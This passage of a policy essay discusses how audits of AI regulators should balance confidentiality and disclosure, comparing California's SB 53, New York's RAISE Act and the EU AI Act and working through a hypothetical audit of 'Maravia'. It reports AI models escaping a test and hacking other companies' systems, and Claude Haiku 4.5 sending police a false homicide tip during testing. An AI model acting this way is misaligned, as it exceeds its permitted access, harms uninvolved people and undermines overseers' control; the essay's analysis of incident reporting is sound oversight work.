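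Nine months is also too slow for findings that ought to be public. By then the developer might have replaced the model whose tests the auditors examined, and readers would learn how well the regulator supervised a product that few people still used. An AI audit should produce both its private warning and its public report sooner.

It may not be obvious which regulators to audit. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier AI laws that California, New York and Illinois have each passed. An audit confined to federal agencies would therefore miss much of the oversight in the United States. Military uses raise a similar problem. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left out defence and national security because governments often regulate them through unpublished documents, and an outsider can't tell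 whether an unpublished rule exists. An audit report should at least list the areas that the auditors could not examine, because readers may otherwise assume that the auditors found no problems there.

### What current law keeps confidential

American state laws already divide AI safety information between the public and the government. They cover what companies disclose, not audits of regulators, but the same division would apply to an audit body because most of the regulator's files came from companies. The table compares SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act as described in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein. Some of the duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

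| Information | California | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| The company's framework for managing catastrophic risk | Public | Public |
| Risk assessments of a model it releases | Public, in summary | Public, in summary |
| Risk assessments of its internal use of models | Confidential summary to the state, normally every three months | Summary to a new state office every three months, with a confidential route |
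| Report of a critical safety incident | To the state within 15 days of discovery, and exempt from public-records requests | To the new office within 72 hours |
| Digest of incidents, without names | To the legislature and governor every year from 2027 | To the legislature and governor from 2028 |

Both states require a company to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's legislature said it made incident reports confidential because their contents could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

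A report may well describe a flaw that attackers could use, and that argument is stronger for those details than for the rest of the report. But California's exemption covers the whole report, including the date and the fact that an incident occurred, and it does not expire. New York's office can write rules that require more information to be published, including after an incident, so it could release details once the danger has passed.

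According to a California Legislature analysis of amendments to the bill, lawmakers dropped a requirement to publish assessments of models that companies use internally and replaced it with confidential summaries. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Outsiders may know least about internal models, since nobody outside the company can try them.

The company decides what to remove from documents it must publish. SB 53 lets it redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The company must describe the kind of redaction and the reason, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. New York has similar rules. No independent reviewer has to approve the redactions, and trade secrets are listed alongside public safety as grounds for them.

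The largest gap comes from the definition of a critical safety incident. In both states, unauthorised access to model weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. If someone copied Ostrel's weights and nobody had yet been killed or injured, Ostrel would have no duty under that heading to report the theft. California's whistleblower provisions use a wider definition that includes damage to property.

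In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's SB 53 did not cover the incident. OpenAI had opposed the law but then asked the state to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

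The EU's AI Act relies more on confidential reporting. A company must publish a summary of the material it used to train a general-purpose model, but it gives the technical documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. If the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, the company must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code, the effectiveness of inspections and audits, and public and national security. An international auditor who wanted to read a European regulator's incident files would need an exception to these rules or have to read the files on site without removing them.

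### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and carried out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police form for tips. The model filled it in, claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched "the description", although the site gave no description of a killer. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not barred it from submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

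The tip did little damage because the website's system marked it as spam and nobody forwarded it to investigators. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The delay had two very unequal parts. Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on 7 October, as CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports, and published its own account two days later:

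72 days to discover + 9 days to tell the police + 2 days to publish = 83 days

Neither California's nor New York's reporting rule would have applied, because a false tip that injured nobody and posed no catastrophic risk isn't a critical safety incident under either definition. If the rules had applied, California's 15-day limit would have made no difference, because Anthropic gave notice nine days after it learned of the incident. New York's 72-hour limit would have brought the notice forward by six days. Neither limit would have shortened the 72 days before Anthropic knew, since both run from when the company learns of the incident. Even when an incident is reportable, the report goes to a state office, and SB 53 contains no general duty to tell the organisation that a model has affected.

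A rule requiring companies to look for incidents would have helped more. Suppose Anthropic had had to review every test with live internet access within a week, and to notify anyone affected within three days of finding a problem. If the review had caught the tip, the police would have heard by 28 July. Reviewing logs is a lot of work. According to Reuters, Anthropic went through 141,006 test sessions to find three earlier cases in which its models had hacked into other companies' systems. In September it disclosed a fourth case, from January. Software can do much of the searching, but companies may not search hard unless somebody asks them to.

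An audit of a regulator could test this with three dates for each incident: when it happened, when the company discovered it, and when the company reported it. If the regulator recorded only the last two, the Philadelphia case would look like a nine-day delay. These dates would rarely help an attacker, so the audit body could publish the average time between them for each regulator.

The case also shows why one rule for a whole report can be too blunt. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) does not name the affected organisations, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That makes sense for another group of cases in the report, in which Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. But the police tip form had no such flaw, and the police identified themselves anyway. Putting several incidents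 in one report may also delay disclosure of the simplest ones, if the company waits until it can safely describe them all.

### One audit, five findings

Suppose an international audit body visits Maravia's AI authority, which employs nine people and supervises four developers, including Ostrel. Before the visit, Maravia signs an agreement that sets the release dates. Maravia can't withhold a passage on its own, but it can ask an independent panel to withhold one under the test that aviation security uses for sensitive details. The auditors make five findings.

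| Finding | Other governments | The public | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authority has no legal power to inspect a developer | Full finding after 30 days | The same, at the same time | Standing rule |
| It has too few staff | Size of the shortage after 30 days; the missing skill once cover arrives, or after 90 days | The same, at the same time | Standing rule; the panel can delay only the missing skill |
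| It ignored signs that Ostrel guards its weights badly | Nothing until auditors confirm a temporary fix; then a general description | The same, at the same time | The panel |
| It did not act on a dangerous test result | The model, the type of danger and advised precautions within three days | The authority's failure after 30 days; the type of danger once safeguards work; the test questions never | The head of the audit, with a later review by the panel |
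| It kept an incident to itself | Dates, company and type of incident after 30 days | The same, at the same time | Standing rule; the affected organisation may withhold its own name |

Maravia's authority receives all five findings in full on the day the auditors confirm them, and Ostrel receives whatever concerns its own systems. The 30-day reports come out before the corrective action plan, which Maravia adds by day 90.

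The missing legal power is the simplest finding to disclose, because the law is public and Ostrel's lawyers have certainly read it. Publication also gives the authority evidence to show a parliament that has refused to change the law, just as some aviation authorities used their audits to ask for money.

The audit body can publish that Maravia needs fifteen staff and has nine. But the auditors also found that nobody at the authority can judge whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and publishing this would show a malicious user which of Ostrel's safeguards no official had checked. Maravia could borrow two biologists from another government within a couple of months, so the audit body leaves this finding out of the report until they start. If they haven't started after 90 days, the audit body publishes it anyway, because Maravia has had time to ask for help and its neighbours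 should know if it didn't.

An inspector at the authority had noted that Ostrel's contractors could copy the model weights from home, but her manager had filed the note without reading it. Ostrel can close the contractors' accounts in an afternoon and has good reason to. The auditors then check the accounts within two weeks. They read the inspector's note at the authority and don't copy it.

If the accounts stay open after two weeks, the audit body can't start by giving the details to governments whose citizens are at risk, as suggested for the cargo gate at Lowen airport, because some of those governments might want the weights. It could instead announce that Maravia has an overdue urgent concern, without naming the subject. The same label would cover a failure to act on a test or to report an incident, so readers couldn't be sure that the concern involved weights. If someone has already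 stolen the weights, secrecy no longer serves much purpose, and other governments need a warning at once.

Whether the audit body should disclose the dangerous test result depends on who can use the model. The authority found that a model Ostrel sells worldwide gave serious help with making a pathogen, and then did nothing for five weeks. Other regulators need to know within days so they can restrict the model or press Ostrel for better safeguards. A hostile government gains little from a warning that names only the type of danger, because it could buy access and run its own tests. If Ostrel used the model only internally, people abroad couldn't misuse it through an ordinary account, and the warning would mainly reveal to rivals what Ostrel had achieved. In that case, the audit body would tell governments and the public only that the authority had no procedure for acting on test results.

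In the last case, an Ostrel model broke into a medical supplier's server in March. Ostrel found out in June and told the authority, which told no one else. The audit body notifies the supplier within 24 hours, because the supplier may still have the flaw and doesn't know anyone used it. Thirty days later, the audit body publishes the dates, Ostrel's name and a plain description, but withholds the technical details until the flaw is repaired. Under a law like California's, the first sign of this incident outside government might have been an anonymous line in a yearly digest.

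Maravia's public page would also carry scores, and these need checking for what a reader could work out from them. Suppose the audit body publishes five area scores, withholds the sixth, on security, and gives an overall average of all six:

- legal powers 40%
- staff 45%
- access to models 60%
- incident reporting 55%
- independence 70%
- overall 48%

The five published scores add up to 270, so anyone can find the sixth:

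6 × 48 − 270 = 18

The audit body meant to keep results such as a security score of 18% from a rival. It should therefore calculate the public average from only the five published areas, which gives 54%, and state that the average excludes security.

### How far to lean towards openness or secrecy

The best argument for more openness is that outsiders can find failures that the regulator has missed or tolerated. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared OpenAI's releases with its published commitments. It alleged that the company had not published risk assessments it had promised, including of "loss of control" dangers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Whether or not the allegation is right, the group could make it because OpenAI's commitments were public. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish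 their safety frameworks, which the major developers were already doing voluntarily.

When a company's answers are confidential or voluntary, outsiders have to rely on what it chooses to say. In a September 2026 letter to Anthropic, US congressman Casar (2026) called the company's reply to his questions about its models' hacking incidents "insufficient". He complained that it had not released the logs or fully answered most of his questions. Anthropic may have had good security reasons to withhold the logs, but nobody without access to them can judge that. An international auditor who had read them could at least report whether the company's public account was accurate.

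A host government may also have more reason to protect an AI developer than to protect an airline. If Ostrel paid a tenth of Maravia's taxes and supplied its army, the authority and the company might both prefer a confidential audit. Other countries that use Ostrel's models have no say in Maravia's politics and perhaps no experts of their own, so they may have to rely on published findings alone.

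On the other side, a mistaken release can do permanent damage, while a mistaken delay can often be put right. If the panel wrongly withholds the staffing details, readers get them three months late, but if it wrongly releases the route to Ostrel's weights, no later decision can recover stolen weights. This is a good reason to keep defences and flaws secret, but not to hide the authority's lack of legal powers.

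Openness could also discourage companies from looking for their own failures. SB 53 did not require Anthropic to report the false tip, which Anthropic found by searching its own logs. If each discovery brings headlines and angry letters, a less careful company may decide not to search. Publishing findings would then hurt only the companies that search. Compulsory log reviews would weaken this objection, because a company that found nothing would have to show that it had looked.

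Secrecy may also be necessary to get the important states to take part. The United States and China did not sign the September statement, and neither is likely to let foreign auditors circulate a list of its leading laboratories' weaknesses. The IMO seems to have accepted secrecy in exchange for participation in 2013, and then spent years asking governments to release their reports. An AI audit body that must start with heavy secrecy should write dates for later release into the first agreement, when states still want something in return for signing.
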